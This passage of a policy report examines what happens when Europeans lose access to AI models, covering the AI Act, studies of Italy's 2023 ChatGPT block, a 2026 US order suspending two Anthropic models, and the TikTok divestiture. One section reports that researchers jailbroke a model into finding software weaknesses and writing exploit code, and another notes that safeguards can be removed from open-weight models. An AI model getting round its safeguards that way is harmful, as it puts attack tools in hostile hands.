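Neither route requires proof that anyone has suffered harm, but under the AI Act the Commission needs evidence about how a model will behave, which may be harder than reading a surveillance law. Tests can miss a dangerous ability, and a company can dispute the results. The Grok case was easier because the harm had already happened in public.

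A fix may also be more complicated than it looks in the table. A company may need only a few days to make a chatbot refuse certain requests. But if the danger lies in the model's capabilities and users keep getting around the refusals, the company may have to retrain the model or limit it to trusted customers. Even then, the fix does not require another country to change its laws.

### Why open-weight models escape much of this

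All these measures work best when a company runs the model on its own computers, because it can then switch off access in one territory or improve the safeguards for everybody overnight. An open-weight model is a set of files that anyone can download. If the Commission had one withdrawn, its maker could take the files off its own website, but copies would remain on users' computers and on other sites. A recall would be impossible in practice because nobody knows who has them. An improved version would not replace the copies already downloaded, and users with some technical skill can remove the safeguards from either version.

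The law also exempts makers of open-source models from producing most of the documentation and from appointing an EU representative, unless the model has systemic risk. The most capable open-weight models therefore formally remain subject to the full procedure. But a maker in China with no office, staff or sales in Europe could ignore a request from the Commission, which would have trouble collecting a fine.

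If a European company builds a product on an open-weight model, that company is responsible for the product. The national authority can act under Article 79 of the AI Act, because the AI Office has sole charge only when the same company or group made both the model and the product. The authority can remove the product from the market, but anyone else can still build the same product from the same model files. The Act exempts purely personal activity, so a person who downloads the model for private use has no duties under it as a user.

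## What happens when people and firms lose access to a model?

In the two best-documented cases, most people probably found a substitute within days. When OpenAI switched off ChatGPT in Italy for four weeks in 2023, researchers found at most a small, brief drop in programmers' output. When the US government's order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models in June 2026, customers could still use its older models and those of its rivals. Both services came back before anyone had to adapt permanently, so neither case shows the effects of a long block or of blocking every American provider at once.

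### What Italian programmers did without ChatGPT

Economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the Italian block twice and got rather different results. The first study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), used records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to compare about 1,800 users in Italy with 6,400 in Austria and France just before and just after the block. Most other events that week would have affected all three countries, so a drop that appears only in Italy is probably due to the block.

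Among users who listed an employer or another organisation, the daily chance of publishing a release (a finished version of a program that other people can download) fell by about half on the first two working days, then recovered.

The 50% drop is small in absolute terms. Only about one in 40 of these users published a release on any given day, so it amounts to roughly two dozen fewer releases among some 960 Italians. Broader measures of their output did not change significantly, and users without an organisation showed no effect.

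*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaces the first version of the study. It adds Spain, raises the number of users to more than 36,000 and counts many more kinds of work. It compares the last Monday to Thursday before the block with the first Monday to Thursday after it, which keeps the Easter holiday out of the data. This time, the study found no significant effect on output overall. Given the margin of error, a fall of more than about 4% in the share of users who produced something on a given day is unlikely.

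Italians did less of one kind of work, closing about a third fewer "issues" (the bug reports and requests that programmers work through), although few users close one on any given day. The evidence for this drop also weakens when the economists correct for the number of outcomes they tested.

Less experienced programmers, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky think ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code whose errors they could not spot, but say it may instead have distracted them.

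*Beyond Code* (2025) instead reports that Italian developers' productivity fell 8.7% immediately after the block. The studies measure output differently, and their results differ on whether it fell at all. Most of the evidence is consistent with a loss of between zero and 10% for a few days.

These programmers also had access to other AI tools. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as people type and ran on OpenAI's technology, still worked in Italy. Kreitmeir and Raschky list Google's Bard as another alternative, but it did not reach the EU until July.

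### What happened to exposed firms

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared the share prices of 228 listed Italian firms with those of 228 firms elsewhere in the EU and the UK, matched by size, profitability and industry. During Italy's four-week block of ChatGPT, Italian firms in the sectors whose work ChatGPT could do or speed up most (information, and professional, scientific and technical services) lost about 9% of their value compared with their foreign counterparts. Small and young firms did about 7% worse than large and old ones. The Italian stock market as a whole showed no significant reaction.

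A 9% loss is very large for a four-week interruption that most people expected to end. Bertomeu and colleagues found no notable rebound in the two months after ChatGPT came back, although prices should have recovered if lost work had caused the fall. They suggest that investors remained worried about regulation in Italy, which seems more plausible than lost productivity.

Chance may also have played a part. The information sector includes telecoms companies and publishers as well, and the calculation gives the largest firms the most weight, so unrelated news about one of them could move the result. The researchers tested other explanations. They found similar results when they compared Italian firms with British ones alone, and the exposed firms had not reacted in the same way when the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italy in 2022.

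Their evidence on financial analysts is stronger, and the journal version concentrates on it. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same Italian companies, so changes at those companies cannot explain a difference between the two groups. During the block, the analysts in Italy used less AI in their reports, judging by tools that detect AI-written text, and they issued fewer earnings forecasts. Forecasts also became less accurate.

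### How much of this still holds in 2026?

All these studies looked at ChatGPT when it was a few months old. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, 8% of EU firms with at least ten employees used any kind of AI in 2023, and 20% did in 2025. In 2023 most people typed a question into a chat window and copied out the answer, so a block took away a tool that helped them do their own work. Firms have since built models into their own software and given them whole tasks. If a firm loses access to such a model, the work stops until an engineer connects another one and checks that it does the job.

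A sudden block would therefore probably harm a firm like that much more than the Italian figures suggest. The finding about beginners is the least likely to hold, because it depended on the mistakes that models made in 2023, and today's models are far better at programming than ChatGPT was then.

Individuals may well recover faster now because they have more alternatives. ChatGPT had few serious rivals in Europe in the spring of 2023, but someone who lost access to it today could switch to Claude or Gemini within minutes.

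Nobody has measured the effects of a long block. Kreitmeir and Raschky's main analysis covered four working days, and the block they studied lasted only four weeks. A firm that has to plan for years without a chatbot faces a different problem from a student who loses access for a month.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for people who defend computer systems against hackers.

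Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards, that got the model to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* summarises press reports that senior US officials considered this dangerous and first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily for everyone. The company reportedly had 90 minutes to respond.

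On Friday, 12 June, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received a formal order to suspend access to its Fable and Mythos models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The order came from the Commerce Department, which enforces US export controls (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). Anthropic switched both models off for every customer that evening.

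Anthropic disputed that the jailbreak justified this. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same weaknesses in the company's tests, and every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Christakis cites a *New York Times* report that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same abilities. The government did not publish its evidence.

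The suspension ended in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic no longer needed an export licence. In return, the company had promised to find and fix security problems on its own initiative, tell officials about malicious use and help write standards for later models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick described the aim of the two weeks of talks as "alignment" with US interests.

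Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens user requests. It blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. But it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

Anthropic could not tell in real time which of its users were foreign. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered people such as a Canadian living in Chicago or an American company's Indian engineer. The order took effect immediately, so the only safe way to comply was to switch the models off.

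The order singled out foreigners because it was based on US export controls. These restrict the release of certain technology to foreign persons, even inside the United States, but don't give the government an obvious way to stop Americans using an American model at home. Christakis examined the alternatives and found none that would have worked as quickly. The president can use emergency economic powers only after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act is mainly a tool for making companies produce things. No American agency can recall AI software in the way that regulators can recall a medicine.

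Christakis concludes that the officials wanted the model offline for everybody and used the only law available to them. European politicians who called the cutoff a "kill switch" aimed at Europe were therefore probably wrong about the motive. That conclusion depends on press accounts of what officials wanted, but the reported request for a voluntary worldwide withdrawal supports it.

In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. If providers build such checks, a future order could cut off foreigners without interrupting Americans' access. American customers would then have much less reason to complain, and the government would have less reason to hurry.

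The suspension also differs from the European cases because the supplier's own government ordered it, in June 2026. Italy's regulator acted for people in Italy, and ChatGPT kept working everywhere else. European users had no regulator or court of their own that could lift the June 2026 order, even though they had nothing to do with the alleged flaw.

### Who kept access, and what the others used

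Some of the roughly 200 organisations testing Mythos Preview, the version Anthropic introduced in April, kept access throughout the US order. They included the American companies Cisco and Dragos, an industrial security company, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin attributes the pattern to the export rule, not to how much anyone needed the model.

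The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost a chance to use Mythos rather than access it already had. Anthropic had offered it a place in Project Glasswing, which would have made it the first EU body with access to the model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). But Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* notes that an ENISA official confirmed in early June that the agency did not have access yet. The two sides were still negotiating how to make access secure, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. Constantin's description of the agency as "cut off" therefore overstates what happened.

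The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* describes how the order came after ENISA had arranged to meet Anthropic, and overshadowed the meeting. The end of the controls did not settle the matter, as Anthropic was still working with the US government on 30 June to give Mythos 5 to more partners in the US and abroad.

Most other customers lost little in practice. Fable 5 had been available for three days, so few firms had time to build anything on it, and all of Anthropic's other models still worked. Most users could go back to what they had used the week before, such as Opus 4.8, or try GPT-5.5. No one appears to have published figures on what they did.

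Users lost quality when they lost access to Fable 5, which Anthropic had launched as its most capable public model and the best available on nearly all the benchmarks the company had tried. Security teams with Mythos 5 lost the most, because Anthropic considered it better than any other model at finding weaknesses in software. The damage would have been far greater if the order had come a year after launch, when firms would have tuned their products to the model.

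### Models that arrive late or never

Europeans also lose access when a company doesn't launch a model in Europe. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta did this most often, with about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK.

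GovAI counts 68 delays and non-releases across the EU and UK and attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation. In nine cases the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Data protection law was the main regulatory obstacle, especially where a company wanted to train on personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video faced more obstacles than text models. The EU had more delays than the UK, although their data protection laws are similar. GovAI attributes the difference to EU regulators, who enforced the rules more aggressively and took longer to clarify how they apply to language models.

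The share blamed on regulation is probably the least certain number in the study. The researchers call their attributions tentative, worked from public sources and did not put the report through formal peer review. Companies rarely announce that a product wasn't ready, and blaming regulators may help them politically. Meta's explanation for its assistant's late arrival in Europe, for example, did not hold up.

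Counting releases also gives minor and major models equal weight. Europeans have seldom had to wait for the best models. The UK has never got the top model on a widely used capabilities index later than the United States did. The EU waited once, for 71 days in 2024, when Claude 3 Opus led the index but Anthropic's web app was not available there. Even then, developers in Europe could use the model through their own software from the first day.

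The delays have become rarer. GovAI found no delays for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026, perhaps because companies now have larger legal departments and regulators have explained the rules better. GovAI also found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases, but its data end before August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on models.

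In the same months, companies gave several powerful models only to selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The researchers think American national security concerns may now restrict Europe's access more than European regulation does. The events of June support this, although a single 19-day suspension is weak evidence.

### Ways around a block

The easiest way round a national block is a virtual private network (VPN), which sends a person's internet traffic through a computer in another country, so that a visitor from Milan seems to come from Zurich. On the first working day after the Italian block, Google searches about VPNs in Italy, measured on a scale of 0 to 100, were 52 points above the level Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated from other EU countries. The average difference over the first week was 21 points.

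The study also covered Tor, a free network that hides where its users are. The number of Italians who reached it through "bridges", entry points that are hard for websites to detect, rose by about 9% that week, while the number who used its ordinary entry points hardly changed.

These figures show that many people looked for a way round the block, but not how many found one. The researchers had no daily data on VPN use. Kreitmeir and Raschky, like Bertomeu and colleagues, also point out that many employers forbid VPNs on their computers. This may explain why the analysts, who tend to work for banks and brokers, showed a clearer effect than the programmers. A hospital or bank that signs a contract with its supplier and pays by invoice can't use a VPN to hide which country it is in.

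A VPN is useless if the company switches a model off everywhere, as Anthropic did. It would also be of little use if the company checked passports or payment details instead of internet addresses.

A blocked model may also remain available inside another company's product, as OpenAI's technology did in Italy through Bing and GitHub Copilot. The American order covered the models themselves, so it ended access through other companies' products as well. When the controls ended, Anthropic had to restore Fable 5 on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds too. An EU order to withdraw a model under the AI Act would probably resemble the American one, since the maker would have to stop supplying the model to other companies.

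Rival models are the most important substitute for a blocked model, which weakens the case for blocking only one. Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was one of the models that could reproduce what Fable 5 had done, so an attacker could have downloaded it while Fable 5 was offline. The order removed a danger only to the extent that Fable 5 could do things other models could not.

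Open-weight models are the hardest to take away, but mainly organisations with engineers and hardware can realistically switch to them. These models may also have weaker safeguards. A block that moves people from a closely monitored service to a model on their own computers can leave the authorities with less control than before.

### What a wider block would do

The consequences grow quickly with the number of providers affected. The estimates below assume a block comes with little warning and lasts several months.

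| Block of | Closest precedent | What most people would use | Probable cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | Fable 5 in 2026 | The same company's previous model | Hours or days of disruption, and the loss of a few months' progress |
| One company | ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 | Rivals, VPNs, or its models inside other products | Days for individuals, weeks or months for firms that built on it |
| All US providers | None | European and Chinese models, open-weight models, VPNs | Months of disruption, higher prices and a lasting loss of quality |

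Losing one model would be an inconvenience for most people. A firm that had built on it would need to rewrite some instructions and repeat its tests, but could keep the same contract and supplier. The loss would be more serious for work that only the newest model can do, such as finding very subtle flaws in software.

Losing access to all of a provider's services would be harder for organisations than for individuals. Stored conversations and custom tools would stay with the old provider, at least until the customer could export them. A hospital would have to check a new supplier's data protection before sending it any letters. The largest users would have the most to move. In June 2026, for instance, Anthropic announced a partnership with the Indian technology company TCS, under which TCS would give Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries.

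The Italian studies can't simply be scaled up to a block of all American providers, because the programmers in them still had American alternatives. If every EU country blocked these services, private users could use VPNs, and multinational firms could move some of the work to their offices in London or Zurich. Neither workaround would help if Washington ordered the cutoff and the providers checked nationality.

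In both cases Europe would need other models. The French company Mistral makes some, and the strongest open-weight ones come from China, whose best models trail the best American ones by months. People could still use these models for much ordinary work, such as summarising documents or answering customers, at a quality that users accepted not long before.

Computing power would be the larger problem. Millions of people and firms would turn to the same few services at once, and many would want to run open-weight models on rented machines. American companies own much of the cloud capacity in Europe, so an American order that also covered cloud services would remove some of the computing power needed to run replacements. Even without such an order, prices would rise and providers would have to ration access until Europe had more chips. A company that had already tested an open-weight model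 on its own hardware might need only days to switch, while most small firms would have to wait for their software suppliers.

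## Do blocks survive political pressure?

Blocks of popular services often give way to political pressure. In the closest American parallel to the Schrems rulings, Congress told TikTok's Chinese owner in 2024 to sell the app's US business or see it banned. The Supreme Court upheld the law, but President Trump declined to enforce it for a year, until new investors took over most of the business. Bans that inconvenience few people, such as those on DeepSeek in government offices, have met much less resistance.

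### The law against TikTok

The US government first tried to ban TikTok without Congress. In August 2020 Trump used emergency economic powers to prohibit dealings with its owner, ByteDance, but federal courts blocked the prohibitions for exceeding those powers, as the Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) explains. The Biden administration then negotiated with ByteDance over a security agreement that would have let it keep the app, but officials eventually decided that the proposal did not reduce the risk enough.

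Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act in April 2024, with large majorities from both parties. The Act bars app stores and hosting companies from distributing, maintaining or updating TikTok in the United States, with fines of up to $5,000 per user. TikTok could avoid the ban through a "qualified divestiture", a sale that the president determines would end Chinese control and rule out cooperation on the recommendation algorithm. ByteDance had 270 days to sell, until 19 January 2025. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that a sale was making progress.

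The US law on TikTok went much further than Europe's data protection rules. The Berlin regulator could only ask Apple and Google to consider removing DeepSeek, whereas Congress made it illegal for them to keep offering TikTok.

TikTok and a group of its users argued that the Act violated their First Amendment right to free speech. On 17 January 2025, two days before the deadline, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It found that the Act was aimed at Chinese control of the platform, not at what people said there. The government therefore only had to show that the Act served an important interest and did not restrict substantially more speech than necessary.

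The justices accepted that keeping China from collecting the data of 170 million Americans was an important government interest. They also thought the restriction was proportionate, because TikTok could stay if ByteDance sold it. TikTok had suggested milder measures, including the security agreement that officials had rejected, but the Court left that choice to the government. Officials also feared that China could secretly manipulate what users saw. The Court did not decide whether that was an acceptable reason, because it believed Congress would have passed the Act over the data concerns alone.

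### How the Supreme Court's test differs from the Schrems test

Neither court required proof that a foreign state had looked at anyone's data. The Supreme Court accepted that China might never have used ByteDance to obtain Americans' data, but held that the government could reasonably fear that it would.

The EU Court of Justice required the Commission to justify allowing the transfers, and reviewed its reasons strictly. The US Supreme Court instead required TikTok to show that Congress's fear was unreasonable, and gave great weight to Congress's predictions. The justices noted that Chinese law obliges companies to help the intelligence services, but did not examine what limits the law sets or whether Americans could seek a remedy in China. China would probably have failed the Schrems test too. But that test applies to allies as well as rivals, while the Supreme Court relied on Congress's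 designation of China as an adversary.

Schrems sued to stop the transfer of his data, while the American users sued to keep TikTok. Schrems could rely on a Charter right and go back to court whenever the Irish regulator hesitated, although he still waited almost ten years for an order. The Act gives individuals no right to have the app removed, so when the president decided not to enforce it, ordinary users had no obvious way to make him.

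The Supreme Court called its holding narrow and said that a law against any other speaker would need a separate analysis. The ruling would help the government defend a ban on a Chinese chatbot, which collects similarly sensitive data, but it does not settle whether courts would uphold one.

### A year without enforcement

Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025) describes how TikTok went offline in the United States shortly after the ruling and came back almost immediately. Apple and Google kept it out of their app stores until 13 February. By then Trump, who had tried to ban the app in 2020, credited it with helping him win the 2024 election, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok ban lifted from US government devices* (2026).

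On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump delayed enforcement of the TikTok ban until 5 April. He then extended the delay to 19 June, 17 September and 16 December. *Executive Order 14352* (Trump, 2025), issued on 25 September, approved the outline of a sale and directed the Justice Department to take no action for another 120 days. It also ruled out penalties for anything companies had done since the ban took effect. Together the delays lasted just over a year, about four times the single extension that Congress had allowed.

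App stores and hosting companies still risked enormous fines if a later government decided to enforce the Act. To reassure them, the Department of Justice wrote to Apple that the company had not broken the law, and irrevocably gave up any claims against it. *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* (Rozenshtein, 2025) describes the reasoning in such letters as a radical theory that lets a president nullify Congress's powers over foreign affairs. The criticism is persuasive, since the Act contains no general power to suspend it. But only the attorney general can enforce the Act, so companies could rely on the letters in practice.

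### The sale and what ByteDance kept

The sale closed on 22 January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait* (2026). A joint venture now runs the American app. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investment firm MGX each own 15% of it, and ByteDance owns 19.9%. The Act treats a company as foreign-controlled once an adversary's investors hold 20%, so ByteDance kept nearly the largest stake allowed. Affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors hold nearly a third, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025).

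The joint venture stores Americans' data in Oracle's US cloud, retrains the recommendation algorithm on that data and decides what content to remove. TikTok's global business still handles advertising and online shopping, according to Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*.

Critics doubt that the TikTok sale ends Chinese influence. Tech Policy Press' *US power play over TikTok did nothing to protect Americans* argues that Oracle can inspect the algorithm but ByteDance still owns the underlying technology. Senator Markey (2026) complained to the joint venture in May that it had disclosed little about its safeguards. It is at least debatable whether the sale complies with the Act's ban on cooperating over the algorithm, but Congress left that judgment to the president, who had arranged the deal.

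Gordon (2026) thinks, in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, that the deal closely resembles a plan ByteDance had proposed years earlier. The main difference is that ByteDance gave up majority ownership, which the agreement it negotiated under Biden would not have required. The threat of a ban therefore achieved something, though probably less than Congress wanted.

The government then dropped its ban on TikTok on federal devices, which a 2022 law had imposed. In July 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) that the law no longer covered the American version, because ByteDance does not control the joint venture. The office relied on a letter from the joint venture's lawyer for the facts about the new safeguards. On 10 August the White House budget director withdrew the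 ban in *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026) and told agencies that TikTok "may be used on government devices". Most Cabinet members were expected to open official accounts, according to Fox Business' *Trump Cabinet joins TikTok after DOJ clears platform for federal use*.

### What US law allows against Chinese AI

Vought's memo concerns only TikTok and does not affect restrictions on Chinese AI companies. The 2024 Act lets the president designate other adversary-country apps that have more than a million monthly users and pose a significant threat to national security. It covers services where people create, share and view content. Chatbots fit this description poorly because their users mostly do not see what others write, though a feature for sharing conversations might bring a chatbot within the Act.

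Under an executive order from May 2019, the Commerce Department can prohibit American dealings in information technology and services from companies controlled by a foreign adversary. In June 2024 it banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States, and Kaspersky began closing its American business within weeks. In January 2025 the department adopted a ban on certain Chinese and Russian software in new connected cars.

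The department could try to ban DeepSeek's app in the same way, without a new law. But its powers come from the same emergency statute that the government used unsuccessfully against TikTok in 2020. That statute does not let the president restrict the import or export of "informational materials", and DeepSeek could argue that a chatbot's answers qualify.

Most American measures against DeepSeek cover only government systems. The US Navy told its staff not to use DeepSeek in January 2025. Texas banned it from state devices at the end of that month, New York and Virginia followed in February, and more states did later. In December 2025 Congress used the annual defence act to require the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. These bans do not stop anyone from using DeepSeek on a private phone, and they are easy to keep in place because officials can use other models at work.

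They also leave DeepSeek's open-weight models available to everyone else. Microsoft and Amazon began offering these models on their own clouds in January 2025, so their customers could use them without sending data to China.

### American pressure on European regulators

The United States has pressed the EU to stop enforcing its digital rules against American companies. In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs over foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations. That August he threatened to raise tariffs on countries that kept such rules and to limit exports of American technology and chips to them. In December the US trade representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies and named several possible targets, including Mistral, Europe's best-known maker of AI models.

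The Commission has continued to issue fines, though political pressure seems to have affected their timing. In early September 2025 it delayed a fine against Google, reportedly because its trade commissioner objected, then announced the €2.95 billion fine a few days later. Trump threatened a trade investigation the same day. In December the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act.

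An order to withdraw an American frontier model would provoke the United States much more than a fine would, and it would also hurt the model's European customers. The Commission would have to consider both effects, because it conducts the EU's trade talks and enforces the AI Act's rules on models. Data protection authorities are not allowed to take instructions from the Commission, and judges cannot exchange a ruling for lower tariffs. American pressure is therefore more likely to prevent a safety block than an annulment of the Data Privacy Framework.

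### The European "kill switch" debate

Europeans worried about being cut off from American technology well before Anthropic's models went offline. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court.

The June 2026 order, which took Anthropic's two newest models offline for everyone, made the fear more concrete. Two days later, the European Commission said such controls should not discriminate, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026).

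Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, considers these fears overblown. Like Christakis, he thinks the order was a response to a security scare, and he argues that a government trying to coerce its allies would have better methods than shutting down its most profitable companies. But Trump's August 2025 threat linked exports of American technology directly to Europe's digital rules, so Europeans did not invent the idea of using access as leverage. Losing access to a model would also harm a hospital that relied on it, even if nobody intended that harm.

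In late June 2026 the EU joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to build a Western supply chain for AI. France had first objected, but dropped its objections after informal assurances that members would not have to copy American export controls on chips. Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital official, travelled to Washington to sign. According to Reiners, his main request was guaranteed future access to advanced American chips and AI models, and he returned without even an informal promise. G7 leaders had also discussed a scheme for "trusted partners" that month.

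Reiners wants Washington to offer such a guarantee, partly to keep Europeans from turning to Chinese suppliers. It would help companies plan, but a president could withdraw it if it rested only on an executive order, and the TikTok case shows that even an act of Congress can go unenforced.

### Europe's alternatives

The Commission began planning to reduce dependence on American technology before the suspension. In April 2025 it set a goal of at least tripling the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. It also proposed up to five "gigafactories", computing centres for training AI with about 100,000 advanced chips each. In October 2025 it encouraged public bodies to favour European AI, especially open-source models.

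More data centres would ease the shortage of computing power that a wide American cutoff would cause, but the most advanced AI chips come largely from the American company Nvidia. The EU has no guarantee of access to those chips either, so Europe could end up running its own models on hardware whose supply Washington controls.

Chinese open-weight models offer a quicker way to replace American ones. Reiners thinks Europeans may find Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi irresistible because they cost much less to run than American models and perform comparably. That overstates their performance, but the gap matters little for much office work, and no foreign government can switch off a model that runs on an organisation's own computers.

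According to Hodge (2026), in *Fears grow over companies' use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI*, European regulators fear that companies are taking on serious risks with cheap Chinese AI, sometimes unknowingly, because other software may contain it. French and German leaders are pushing for a trade measure that could close whole European markets to Chinese goods.

China may itself limit foreign access to its most advanced AI models. Its commerce ministry discussed such limits in June and July 2026 with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The talks covered both closed and open models. Officials had not settled the scope, and the limits might apply only to future models or never take effect.

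A group of Chinese legal experts had already suggested a graded system in May. Developers of simple open-source tools would only have to register them, more advanced tools would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. The system could not recall models that Europeans have already downloaded, but those models would gradually become outdated.

### Do governments always negotiate a replacement?

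One reading of these cases is that cutting off a service is so damaging that governments will always negotiate a way to keep it. The 2016 and 2023 replacement deals for data transfers fit this reading, and the second came in time to spare Meta from its suspension order. The TikTok case also fits. A president kept the app running until a sale by declining to enforce an act of Congress that the Supreme Court had upheld.

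Some blocks do survive political pressure. India banned TikTok in June 2020, after a deadly border clash with China, although the app had about 200 million users there. The ban lasted more than five years without a replacement deal, while Instagram, YouTube and Indian apps took over much of the audience. The Kaspersky ban and Italy's order against DeepSeek also led to no deal. A large number of users does not protect a service if they have good substitutes and the government has a political reason to hold firm. By contrast, when the EU's top court struck down the transatlantic data transfer agreements in 2015 and 2020, European companies had no comparable substitute for American cloud services, and neither the Commission nor the member states wanted the transfers to stop.

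On the other reading, the rulings work because they force governments to negotiate, and the evidence for this is fairly good. Washington probably would not have created the ombudsperson or the review court without the threat to data flows. Similarly, ByteDance gave up its majority stake in TikTok only after Congress threatened to ban the app.

Over 13 years, Schrems's complaints have led to improvements in American privacy protections, but the next president could undo all of them.

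People who favour the second reading may add that the threat of a cutoff will grow stronger as Europe comes to depend on AI. American AI companies will have more European revenue to lose, which gives them a reason to press Washington for concessions. But Europe will also have more to lose, so a threat from the Commission may become less believable. A court ruling is a more credible threat because it takes effect whether or not anyone expected it. Judges do consider cost, however. Irish courts paused the order against TikTok largely because compliance would have been so expensive, and judges would have a stronger reason to pause an order that interrupted thousands of hospitals and firms.

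AI also gives the United States leverage that it lacked in the data transfer disputes, when American companies wanted data that Europe could withhold. Europe wants frontier models that the United States controls, and the US government can cut off the supply first, as it did in June 2026.
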